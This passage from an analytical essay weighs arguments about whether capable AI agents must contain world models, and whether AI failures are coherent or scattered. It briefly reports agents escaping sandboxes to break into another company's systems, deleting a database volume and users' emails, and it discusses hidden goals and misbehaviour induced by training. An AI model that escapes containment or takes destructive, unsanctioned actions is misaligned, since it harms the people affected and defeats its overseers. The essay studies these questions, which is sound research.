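Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent sees the whole state of the environment and always makes the same choice in the same situation. Neither is true of an agent built on a language model, which sees only what its tools return and picks each token partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

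The original theorem is about probabilities, so it already allows for randomness in the environment. Randomness in the agent is harder to handle, because if an agent tosses a coin between two bets, its choice doesn't show which is better. One of the two bets must come true, so tossing a coin wins half the time, which is at least half as often as the best possible agent wins. Cifuentes therefore has to require a failure rate below 0.5. His bound is also weaker than the original. For *P* = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the largest possible error rises from 0.11 to 0.19 at depth 51, and from 0.03 to 0.05 at depth 501.

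The result for partly observed environments is harder to believe. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent and the agent never knows whether the server is running. This is because the goals concern the real state of the server, whether or not the agent can see it. The agent only has to know the odds when it places its bet. It can then act at random, and it will eventually make enough restarts to settle the bet. Cifuentes points out that such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so.

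The result depends on conditions that real tasks often don't meet. It assumes the agent has unlimited time, and Cifuentes warns that a penalty for slowness might make it false. The result also fails if success depends only on what the agent observes, because an agent that sees the same thing everywhere would then have no reason to learn anything about the server.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) instead tests agents on predictions of what they will observe. He finds that success on these predictions does not in general reveal the hidden probabilities, because different hidden worlds can produce the same observations, but it does require memory. Suppose two servers look identical on the screen, but one has already failed to restart five times. If that history makes its next restart much less likely to work, an agent that bets well on both servers must remember something that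 distinguishes them.

Nayebi's and Cifuentes's results on whether an observer can recover a model when the agent can't see everything are compatible, though they may seem to conflict. Cifuentes sets goals about the real state, while Nayebi sets goals about observations. For most practical purposes Nayebi's version is more realistic. A company that tests an agent usually knows a lot about the test environment, but an agent at work learns whether it has succeeded from what its tools report.

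Nayebi also relaxes the requirement that the agent do well on every goal. In fully observed environments, if the agent does well on average across a set of test bets, its choices contain a model that is accurate on average.

### Models in pieces

Hardly any agent could meet the demand, but it can be relaxed. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an agent is less than perfect and chooses only by its current state and goal, no bound below one on its failure rate holds at every depth. Small shortfalls multiply, so if an agent does 1% worse than the best possible agent at some step, and a goal requires that step 500 times, it will succeed only about 0.7% as often as the best possible agent.

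Lu and colleagues respond by looking at each transition (a single step from one state to another by a given action) separately. If an agent does well on bets about one transition, its model of that transition must be accurate, even if it does badly elsewhere. Their guarantee is also tighter for shorter goals. With *P* = 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 51, the error is at most about 0.04, compared with 0.11 in the original theorem. But their procedure needs the true probability to certify the agent's estimate.

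Real tasks often depend on a few critical steps, such as logging in to a website, choosing the right version of a product and submitting the order. An agent that models those steps well can be completely wrong about the rest of the site and still buy the right thing.

An agent's model may be accurate only for the situations it meets on the way to its goal, and most of the people it could harm are outside those situations. Nayebi says that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between situations that its goals never test. If nobody has ever tested an agent on what its clean-up scripts do to other people's files, its success at long tasks is no evidence that it knows. This is consistent with the cases in which capable agents have missed hazards.

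### Two directions of inference

Richens's theorem supports the sceptic's premise B2, that coherent long plans need understanding. If "understanding" means a world model, the theorem proves something like B2, at least for agents that plan well across many goals. It also shows how accurate the model must be. If the model recovered from an agent puts *P* at 0.7 when the truth is 0.5, the agent can't keep its failure rate at or below 0.1 on every goal of depth 15. If the error were only 0.05, the agent couldn't meet that standard on every goal of depth 224.

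If an agent keeps its failure rate to 0.1 on every goal of depth 501, it has a good world model. In this sense it has understanding, so B3, the premise that AI systems lack understanding, is false of that agent. A sceptic who sees a system carry out varied long plans successfully can no longer claim that it has no model of what its actions do.

The theorem therefore doesn't favor either side. It links a fact about planning to a fact about models, so people have to establish one before they can infer the other. Richens and colleagues think it is usually better to start from competence at planning, because people can measure it.

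Competence is easier to measure than understanding, but no existing benchmark measures it in the way the theorem requires. To find an agent's failure rate, researchers would have to know how often the best possible agent would succeed, and nobody knows that for ordinary office work. METR measures task length in hours of human work, which can't be converted into a number of sub-goals. Success at a 20-hour programming task is good evidence that an agent has a model of something, but we can't use the hours in the formula to calculate how accurate the model is. To measure its accuracy, researchers have to test its predictions directly.

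A sceptic could also fairly object that an agent that succeeds in a narrow demonstration may have memorised its plans. A washing machine reliably completes a long series of steps because its designers fixed the series in advance, and a thief who has a safe's combination doesn't need to know how the lock works. The theorem doesn't apply to either of them, because it requires success across many goals.

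However, the proof relies on success at only about as many goals as there are values of *k* to test, for each probability that the observer wants to recover. Cifuentes shows that if the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation, goals with two alternatives are enough, such as a choice between one success and twenty failures in a row. Still, even the small environment in the experiment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. A real computer has far too many to test them all, so success on a benchmark can support the conclusion only for the parts of the world that the benchmark covers.

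The objection about memorised plans also affects argument B. A catastrophe would take only one successful plan, whereas the theorem is about agents that succeed at many. To apply the theorem, the sceptic has to add that no fixed plan would work, perhaps because people would respond and the system would have to adapt. That is plausible, but the theorem does not prove it.

Defenders of A can also argue that training an agent only on harmless long tasks doesn't prevent it from acquiring a world model that would be useful for harmful ones. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate world model can guide an agent towards any well-defined objective in the same environment without more practice. For example, an agent that has learned to keep a network of servers running through every kind of fault has also acquired most of the information it would need to bring the network down.

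The same fact might help people oversee the agent. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting the model from a capable agent and using it to check whether the agent's plans are safe. The guarantee of the model's accuracy improves as agents get better at deep goals, and the worst plans would be the ones that pursue such goals. But if the model is only partly accurate, a plan could pass the check because the agent and its overseers are relying on the same mistake.

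### What kind of understanding the theorem finds

The recovered model is information that an observer can work out from the agent's choices. It need not be a separate part of the agent, and the agent need not consult it. Richens and colleagues state that their proof neither shows that the agent uses the model to plan nor settles what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

Blockhead, the imaginary machine that looks up every reply in a table, illustrates this. Suppose the table lists the right first action for every bet about the server. An observer could recover *P* by finding where the entries change. The table therefore contains a world model in the theorem's sense, although looking up an entry involves no prediction and nobody supposes that a table is conscious. So the theorem does not support B2 if "understanding" means conscious understanding, but it does rule out a capable general planner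 whose choices contain no information about the effects of its actions.

The probabilities recovered by the theorem of Richens and colleagues have to match the real environment, so an observer cannot use it to read beliefs into any behaviour they like. Some older theorems in decision theory lack this requirement. They show that anyone whose choices are consistent enough behaves as if they had certain beliefs and preferences, and Richens and colleagues point out that an observer might fit such beliefs even to a policy of choosing at random. Their own theorem does not imply that such a policy has a model, because it favours neither bet and its choices therefore carry no information about the probabilities. The original version covers only agents that always make the same choice in the same situation, and Cifuentes requires a failure rate below 0.5, which tossing a coin cannot guarantee.

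The theorem also doesn't show that the agent has explanatory grasp. Suppose the agent restarts the server and it stays down. The agent's model includes the chance that waiting works in general, but it doesn't determine whether waiting would have worked this time, because the fault that made the restart fail might or might not have made waiting fail too. Nayebi proves that even a perfect model of this kind can't, in general, answer questions about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

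The agent also doesn't have to know which of two simultaneous changes causes the other. If a server's disk fills up whenever its database slows down, an agent can plan well knowing only that the two happen together. Richens and colleagues contrast this with an earlier theorem by two of them, which shows that an agent needs causal knowledge if it has to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment. An agent therefore needs less understanding to pursue new goals in a familiar environment than to keep pursuing the same goal as the environment changes.

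The theorem assumes a world that is familiar in this sense, since its probabilities never change. That assumption would fail if an opponent learned from the agent's earlier moves, or if a company installed new software halfway through the plan.

A more serious restriction is that the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The proof needs this because the agent has to return to the same starting point to repeat its attempts, as when it takes the server down and restarts it. It can't delete the only copy of a database 25 times, because the first deletion can't be undone. With a single attempt, a bet of this kind shows only whether the agent acts as if the outcome's probability is above or below one half.

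Catastrophes are by definition hard to reverse, so the theorem strictly applies only to worlds in which they cannot happen. Irreversible actions presumably don't make prediction less necessary, since an agent that can't undo a step has more reason to know where it leads. But this is a common-sense argument that the theorem does not prove.

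## How accurate agents' world models are

Only measurement can settle whether today's agents can predict well enough to carry out long plans. Yann LeCun thinks they cannot. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for his work on neural networks, and left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, which is trying to build a different kind of AI. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes his warning that almost no current agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, and that acting without this ability "might be dangerous".

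In *World Models*, his slides for that lecture, LeCun (2026) contrasts two ways of building an agent. In the first, the agent goes straight from a situation to an action, as a driver brakes by reflex, and he thinks agents built on language models work this way. In the second, the agent uses a world model to predict the results of various actions, then searches for a series of actions that achieves the goal.

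LeCun thinks text is the wrong material for learning a world model. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and taken in about 1.1 × 10^14 bytes through the eyes, slightly more than all the text used to train a typical large language model. In slides from two years earlier, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), he estimated that the child had taken in 50 times as much data as the model, because he assumed that each nerve fibre carried ten times as much and that the model trained on less text. His argument depends more on content than quantity, since he holds that most of what people and animals know is not verbal.

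### Disaster without extinction

LeCun told Fortune that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). A Korean news report quotes him as saying in October that an AI takeover is science fiction and that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

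Yet two websites quote LeCun as calling agents built on language models "a recipe for disaster". Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026) is an unsigned summary of an interview at Davos, dated 28 January 2026. Toback's *The Agentic Surge* (2026) attributes the phrase to an article by LeCun and wrongly says he still works for Meta. Neither is strong evidence of his exact words, but the opinion is certainly his. Kahn's *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (2026) quotes him as saying in January 2026 that he could not imagine building agents that cannot predict the consequences of their actions.

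The two claims are compatible if the disaster is an accident. An agent that cannot predict what its commands will do may delete the wrong database, and for the same reason it cannot work through a plan to take over the world. LeCun therefore agrees with defenders of A about local damage and with defenders of B about catastrophe.

LeCun explains the attack on Hugging Face in a similar way. He told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in badly designed sandboxes, which are isolated environments for testing software, and that such incidents are entirely preventable. A leak in a sandbox explains how the agents could get out, but they also had to find the leak and then break into another company's systems. That took some mixture of prediction and trial and error, and LeCun's explanation leaves open how much of each was involved.

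In Seoul, he reassured his audience that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. That is harder to reconcile with what he said in his 2024 slides, that nobody can make these models non-toxic or controllable. He may mean that fine-tuning makes dangerous answers rarer without ruling them out. If so, fine-tuning protects more against everyday misuse than against a catastrophe that has to happen only once.

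### The multiplying-error argument

LeCun also has a mathematical argument that language models are "doomed", a claim he was still making in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. He pictures all possible answers as the branches of a tree, only a few of which are correct. Each new token has some probability *e* of leaving the correct branches, and there is no way back. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

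(1 − *e*)^*n*,

which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. The same formula applies to an agent if *n* counts its actions and any mistake ruins the task.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at which success becomes an even bet | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99% |

LeCun emphasises how quickly success declines with length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the same formula to show how small gains in accuracy per step lengthen the tasks a model can complete. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% gains less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but it can complete tasks ten times as long. Progress can therefore seem to be slowing on short tests while the length of task a model can handle grows exponentially.

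So the formula shows that language models are doomed only if there is a lower limit on *e*, and LeCun's argument doesn't include one. The formula also applies only if every step is equally risky, whatever happened before, and mistakes can't be repaired, and neither is true of today's agents.

### Errors that breed errors

Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that requires no planning and almost no knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

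Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But by the fifteenth turn, even the best of them, with 32 billion weights, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95% per turn would produce this result, but the model was clearly more accurate than that on the first turn. So the models became less accurate as they went along, whereas people usually improve with practice.

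To find out why, the researchers replaced the record of earlier turns with one they had written, with a chosen number of mistakes. Even when the record was perfect, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. The more mistakes the record contained, the less accurate they were, probably because training on text teaches a model to continue a text in the same way, so a page of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely. Larger models generally lasted for more turns, but mistakes in the record still made them less accurate.

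Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes. They could also do far more in a single turn. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not manage even four additions, but its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed over 100 and OpenAI's GPT-5 over 2,100. R1 and GPT-5 came out in 2025, and LeCun's original slides are older than any of the reasoning models in the test.

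The experiment also makes failure on long tasks weaker evidence that a system lacks a world model. The researchers had given the models the plan and all the facts they needed, so the models failed in execution. A bookkeeper who understands addition can likewise make a mistake in a column of 500 figures.

LeCun's formula treats a task as failed after the first mistake, so its prediction doesn't get worse if that mistake leads to others. For a given average number of mistakes, clustering leaves more runs with none. If an agent makes one mistake per 100 steps on average, 37% of its 100-step runs will be perfect when the mistakes are independent, compared with at least 90% when they always come in bursts of ten. But clustering makes recovery harder, because an agent is least likely to act correctly just after a mistake.

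### Noticing and repairing mistakes

Suppose an agent notices and repairs a fraction *c* of its mistakes before they do any damage. Its chance of completing *n* steps becomes

(1 − *e*(1 − *c*))^*n*.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of succeeding at a 69-step task. If it also repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, it has the same chance at a 693-step task. Repairing nine out of ten mistakes is as good as making a tenth as many, and it may be much easier. For example, a programmer who runs tests after every change can fix the mistakes they reveal, so the code doesn't have to be perfect when first written.

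Checking an agent's work can greatly reduce how accurate the agent needs to be, as it did in Claude's 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If mistakes could not have been corrected, Claude would have needed an error rate of about one line in 25 million to have an even chance of getting every line right. Because Lean rejected invalid steps, Claude could succeed with a much higher error rate.

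LeCun accepts that language models do well at mathematics and programming. Gamble's *AI for the Real World* quotes his explanation that in these fields the manipulation of symbols is "kind of the substrate of reasoning". But his formula makes no exception for symbols. A proof is a long string of tokens that a single mistake can invalidate, so mathematics should have been one of the first tasks at which language models failed, and his 2024 slides did list it among the things such models are not good for. Quick and reliable checking explains their success better. If that is right, whether an agent can find and undo its mistakes matters more than whether its task involves symbols or the physical world.

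Developers can also improve recovery without changing the model. Long tasks often fail because of a wrong assumption made many steps earlier, and an agent that only retries the latest step will not find it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents*, built a program that keeps a list of possible explanations for a failure. It tests each explanation on a temporary copy of the system, tries the most promising repair, and returns to the last good state if the repair doesn't help. It also keeps what the failed attempt revealed, which can change how it ranks the other explanations. On 113 command-line tasks, the program raised scores by 5.1 percentage points compared with letting the agent continue.

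That is a modest gain, and the program needs an automatic score for each attempt and a saved state to return to, which many real tasks lack. The agent at PocketOS had neither when it deleted the volume. Suppose an agent is 99% accurate at each step, 5% of its mistakes are irreversible, and it repairs the rest. Its chance of success then falls to 50% at about 1,386 steps. Only better prediction can improve on this, because the agent has to avoid irreversible mistakes rather than catch them afterward.

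### Good performance with a bad map

Researchers have also tested models' predictions more directly. An early example, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), trained small models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models almost always gave legal turns and reached the right destination. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' directions contained many streets that do not exist, some of which would have to pass over others. When the researchers forced a detour on about 1% of turns, the success rate of a model trained on efficient routes fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds.

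A model trained on random wandering handled detours much better, presumably because it had seen parts of the city that an efficient driver never visits. The bad maps were therefore due at least partly to the choice of training journeys, and not just to next-token prediction.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that could predict orbits, as Kepler could, had also learned Newton's law of gravity. The researchers trained a model on the orbits of simulated planets until it predicted their positions accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet and looked for a formula that matched its predictions. The formula did not resemble Newton's law, and different samples of solar systems gave different formulas, so the model had learned to predict orbits without finding the single law behind them.

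These results show that a model can succeed on familiar tasks even when its world model is badly wrong, and that a small disturbance can reveal the errors. The models were small and trained only on taxi journeys or orbits, so the results do not establish how accurate a modern agent's world model is.

More recently, Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, tracked agents' errors over whole tasks. The agents handled customer requests, answered questions that required research, and did household tasks in a text-based game. After each step, Song and Cai compared the state of the world implied by the agent's record with the true state. An agent might, for example, proceed as if a customer's order had already been changed when it had not.

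The errors clustered, as in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. Agents also kept taking valid actions after their overall picture had become wrong. On the research questions, the gap between the validity of their actions and the accuracy of their picture was largest when agents drew intermediate conclusions. It reached 0.857 on a scale where 1 would mean that every action was valid and the picture was completely wrong. Someone who checks only whether each action is valid could therefore miss the problem.

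In the household tasks, however, the agents often recovered from a wrong belief, and the damage from an early error did not grow without limit. The comparison could also miss some of what an agent knew, because Song and Cai inferred its beliefs from the record of what it wrote and did. Mythos 5 seems to have had information that it never wrote down or acted on when it attacked real systems.

### Accurate steps and bad plans

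Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, found that a world model's accuracy at predicting the next step, an obvious measure of its quality, can be a poor guide to planning. He tested LeWorldModel, which LeCun presented in his 2026 slides as an example of his approach. The system learns to predict the effects of actions from images, then uses those predictions to plan. The task was to move a dot to a target in a simple arena of two rooms joined by a door.

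Singh compared three trained versions of the system, and the worst had about seven times the one-step error of the best. When the target was 25 video frames away, the more accurate versions reached it more often. When it was 100 frames away, the two most accurate versions ended up farther from the target than a program that moved at random, and the least accurate version was by far the best planner.

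The reversal could be a fluke, because it comes from three versions of one small system on one toy task, and Singh trained each of his own versions only once. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supports the broader point. It treats predicting one step and simulating many steps as separate levels of ability, since a simulation has to remain realistic when each prediction builds on the last. An error that barely affects average accuracy can ruin long plans if it occurs at the door between the rooms, which every long route has to use.

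Singh's result also matters for LeCun's plan to make AI safe. LeCun has no doubt that machines will eventually surpass people, and he hopes to build the world models that he says agents lack. To control such machines, he proposes guardrails, which are fixed safety rules that the machine must satisfy while it searches for a plan. But the machine would apply these rules to the states it predicts, so they can only be as reliable as its predictions. A guardrail against deleting customers' data would not have stopped the agent at PocketOS from deleting the volume, because the agent had guessed that only test data would be affected.

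### What agents can do now

The best evidence against the claim that language models cannot plan is the performance of agents built on them. METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. They also found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with the seven months that Sinha and colleagues had cited from METR's work the year before.

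If an agent's risk of a fatal mistake (one it fails to repair) is constant, a time horizon of one hour means one such mistake for every 87 minutes of human work on average, and a horizon of 27 hours means one for every 39 hours. A typical agent also makes many mistakes that are not fatal. The multiplying-error argument was right that some mistakes would ruin long tasks, but it gave no reason to expect those mistakes to remain so frequent.

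A 50% chance of success is a low standard, however. On the same assumption, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. Its lower reliability on longer tasks matters a great deal if a failure does damage or alerts someone who will stop the next attempt, but little if the user can run the agent again.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on a wider range of work, using real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People judge whether a client would find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. According to Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, that model reached 41.3% in November 2026, roughly twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

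Projects in architecture and animation require objects to keep their shape from one view to the next, which is close to the kind of knowledge that LeCun says language models cannot get from text. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year is therefore some evidence against his claim. But even the best agent falls short on most of the projects, and mistakes matter much less in drawing a building than in constructing one.

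Neither benchmark shows how much of an agent's success comes from prediction. In a day of programming, an agent can run its code hundreds of times and correct whatever fails, so it may need to predict only a little way ahead. This resembles Rodney Brooks's advice to look at the world instead of modelling it. The theorem linking long plans to world models concerns agents that must commit to a plan before they can look. To find out how well agents would do under that constraint, researchers would have to limit the agents' chances to test and retry.

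METR's time horizon also covers only tasks whose answers someone can check. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving at work that is hard to score, but there is no comparable figure for it. The Remote Labor Index includes work that requires human judgment, but its panel compares the finished files and has little reason to ask what else the agent did, so an agent that deleted someone's photographs while completing a project could still get full marks.

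Most importantly, nobody in these tests is trying to make the agent fail. Suppose an agent meets 1,000 kinds of situation equally often and always fails in one of them but never in the others. Its accuracy is 99.9%, so in ordinary work it has about a 50% chance of completing 693 steps without failing. But an opponent who knows which situation it fails in can create that situation on the first step. KataGo also had an excellent record until researchers trained a program to look for positions it misjudged.

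## Whether AI failures are coherent

An opponent can exploit an agent's mistake only if the agent will repeat it. Consistency also matters when the agent itself is the danger, because errors in the same direction add up. If each wrong action moves the world one small step, 10,000 actions in the same direction move it 10,000 steps, but 10,000 in random directions typically move it only about 100, because the distance then grows with the square root of the number of actions. A system that errs randomly can still do damage along the way, but it can't steadily pursue a wrong goal.

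In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, now a researcher at Anthropic, proposed that AI systems might fail in this scattered way. According to *Notes on the Hot Mess Theory of AI Misalignment*, he suggested that the capability a system brings to an objective is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If so, a system with an accurate world model might still be unable to carry out the long, coherent plans that, according to B1, a catastrophe requires.

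Sohl-Dickstein also suspected that more intelligent entities are less coherent. He asked five people to rank 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others to rank them by how well a single goal explained their behaviour. The entities that seemed more intelligent to the first group tended to seem less coherent to the second. However, the survey measured only people's impressions, and an entity with many goals may look incoherent even if it pursues all of them well.

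### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for the same pattern in the mistakes of AI models. They ran a model at least 30 times on each question and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. Error-incoherence is the share of that error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistake every time, and close to 1 if its mistakes have almost nothing in common.

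For example, a question might have four possible answers, of which A is correct. Each answer becomes four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0). The error of a run is the sum of the squared differences from the correct answer, which is 0 for A and 2 for anything else. The bias is how far the average of the model's answers over all its runs is from the correct answer. The variance is the average squared distance between the runs and their average.

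| Answers over many runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C and D equally often | 2 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| A in 90% of runs, B in 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The models in the top two rows are wrong every time. One gives the same wrong answer in every run, so all of its error is bias. The other spreads its answers evenly across the wrong options, so a third of its error is variance. That share is no higher because the model consistently avoids A, the correct answer.

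For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a logarithmic version of this calculation, and they report that the version above gives similar results.

### Longer reasoning, larger models

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested the reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 family. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software, and answered safety questions, such as how they would react to being disconnected. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers in almost every run, though the researchers picked this example for its unusually high variance.

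Their clearest finding was that, on every kind of task, error-incoherence was higher where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The pattern also appeared within single questions. When the researchers split the runs on each question into a shorter and a longer half, the longer half had much higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

Model size had mixed effects on coherence. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but rose slightly on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers take this to mean that the models learned the right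 target sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

When Hägele and colleagues averaged *E* of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the variance fell in proportion to 1/*E* and the bias stayed the same. In the table, averaging would correct the model that is right 90% of the time but would not help the one that always answers B. The researchers add that averaging is often impractical for agents, whose actions may be irreversible.

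Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody trained into the system. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They make an exception for goals that people train into a system by mistake. As models improve, variance should shrink, and so should the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded. Neither change would fix training that rewarded the wrong thing, such as users' approval of a chatbot, and they worry that errors of this kind would then dominate.

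### Does the score measure coherence?

The most basic objection is that error-incoherence has little to do with what people usually mean by coherence. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as extremely coherent. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent, even though it is hardly ever wrong. Variation also isn't always a defect. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably on purpose, and someone who doesn't care which of two options they get may choose differently each time.

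This objection is valid, and the study's team largely accepted it. One of them agreed in a reply to the critique that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured, the consistency of errors between runs. The revised version of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence", but the conference's abstract still has the old term.

The name would matter less if the score at least tracked consistency, but it also rises with accuracy. Suppose a model gives the correct answer A in a share *g* of its runs and B in the rest. Its error is 2(1 − *g*) and its bias² is 2(1 − *g*)², so its error-incoherence is

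1 − (1 − *g*) = *g*.

The model's error-incoherence score equals its accuracy. If its accuracy improves from 60% to 90%, the score rises from 0.6 to 0.9, even though the model departs from its usual answer in 10% of runs instead of 40%.

In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) found an even stronger effect in the logarithmic version. There, a model that is right in eight runs out of nine scores 1.000, while a model that gives the same wrong answer in eight runs out of nine scores 0.125. They then applied four other measures to the original data, such as how often two runs of the same question disagree. By all four measures, the largest model in each of three families was more consistent than the smallest on the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions. The result was the same for the science questions.

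The critics are right about size, since larger models were often more coherent even by the study's own measure. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* notes that in the Gemma 3 family the incoherence score fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest. The experiment with small imitators is evidence against this, but the critique argues that their bias came from a lack of ability. Being too small to follow the path to the target does not mean that a model has a different target.

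The finding about length is less vulnerable to this criticism. Models were less accurate on questions that made them reason for longer, and lower accuracy would tend to reduce the score, but the score rose. Length is also correlated with difficulty, since hard questions produce both long reasoning and scattered answers. Comparing runs of the same question removes most, but not all, of that problem. Longer reasoning may be able to reach more of the possible answers, whichever model produces it, and a model that happens to be unsure in one run may both reason for longer and give an unusual answer. So the correlation is real, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning makes a model less consistent. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4.

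### Accidents can be consistent

Hägele and colleagues treat variance as the sign of an accident and bias as the sign of a wrong goal. This is the weakest step in their argument, because many accidents happen consistently. In the ROGUE-AI experiments, for example, a model that caused harm usually did so again when the researchers reran it. Their measure would count these accidents as mostly bias. Yet a model that repeatedly misses the same hazard has no goal of deleting files.

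A system with high error-incoherence can also be dangerous, because the measure compares separate runs, whereas a plan unfolds within one. An agent might adopt a different wrong goal each time someone starts it, then stick to that goal for weeks. Its errors would vary greatly between runs, but each run could still be dangerous. The variation would not stop any one copy, though it would offer some protection because copies with different goals would be less likely to work together.

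Variance also combines several kinds of failure that need different remedies. An agent may lose an instruction during a long session, as the assistant that deleted 200 emails did. It may never look for the information it needs, like the agent at PocketOS. Or it may have the information and still act badly, in which case reminders and extra checks would do little. This objection doesn't refute the finding about length, but it means the finding is little help in deciding what to fix.

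On hard tasks, 2025 models often failed differently from one run to the next, which is some evidence that those failures did not come from a fixed wrong goal. This is weak evidence about a system with a hidden goal, because such a system might answer test questions correctly. The study also doesn't show how long a system can stay on course when it succeeds, and the time horizons of agents have grown quickly since.

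### Newer models and damaged ones

Graham and colleagues also tested consistency in a way that tries to exclude harmless variation. They wrote 175 short questions that a sincere speaker should answer consistently, such as what the model would do if it found a way to copy itself beyond its developers' control. They asked each question 20 times, and another model counted replies as different positions only if one speaker couldn't sincerely hold both. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5, averaged about 1.06 positions per question, so they showed little incoherence in what they said about themselves and their values.

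The test detects only blatant contradictions. Graham and colleagues also acknowledge that the questions may favour these models, because companies train them on similar topics. A model that makes consistent statements can still act inconsistently, as ChatGPT's conversations with people in psychosis showed.

Models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave were much less consistent. One was a version of GPT-4.1 given extra training on insecure code, which is known to make a model behave badly in many other ways. When asked 20 times to say who it was, it gave five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 always took the same position. This seems to support the hot mess theory, but the narrowness of the training may have caused the inconsistency. Graham and colleagues trained other models on politically slanted answers about economics, which also made them less consistent.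 Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data restored their consistency, even though the slanted answers were still in the training data. Graham and colleagues ran only a few trials of this kind, but if the result holds up, a model can acquire an unwanted tendency without becoming incoherent.

Models' preferences are less stable than their stated positions. A model that prefers one option to another should still prefer that option when it gets better, but models at every level of ability often fail this test. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) found in *Incoherent Values?* that turning on reasoning raised the scores of three GPT-5.4 models on a strict version of the test by 17 to 33 percentage points, with the largest gain in the smallest model. Increasing a model's size helped less evenly. An agent with such unstable preferences would pursue any single goal poorly, and reasoning seems to reduce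 the problem without removing it.

### Errors that spread between agents

Even if one agent's errors are random, the errors of many agents may be correlated. Independent errors partly cancel out. Suppose 256 agents each push one step in a wrong direction. If the directions are independent, their combined push is typically about 16 steps. If the correlation between any two agents is 0.1, it is about 82 steps, and if they all push the same way, it is 256. Agents that read one another's work are unlikely to make independent errors.

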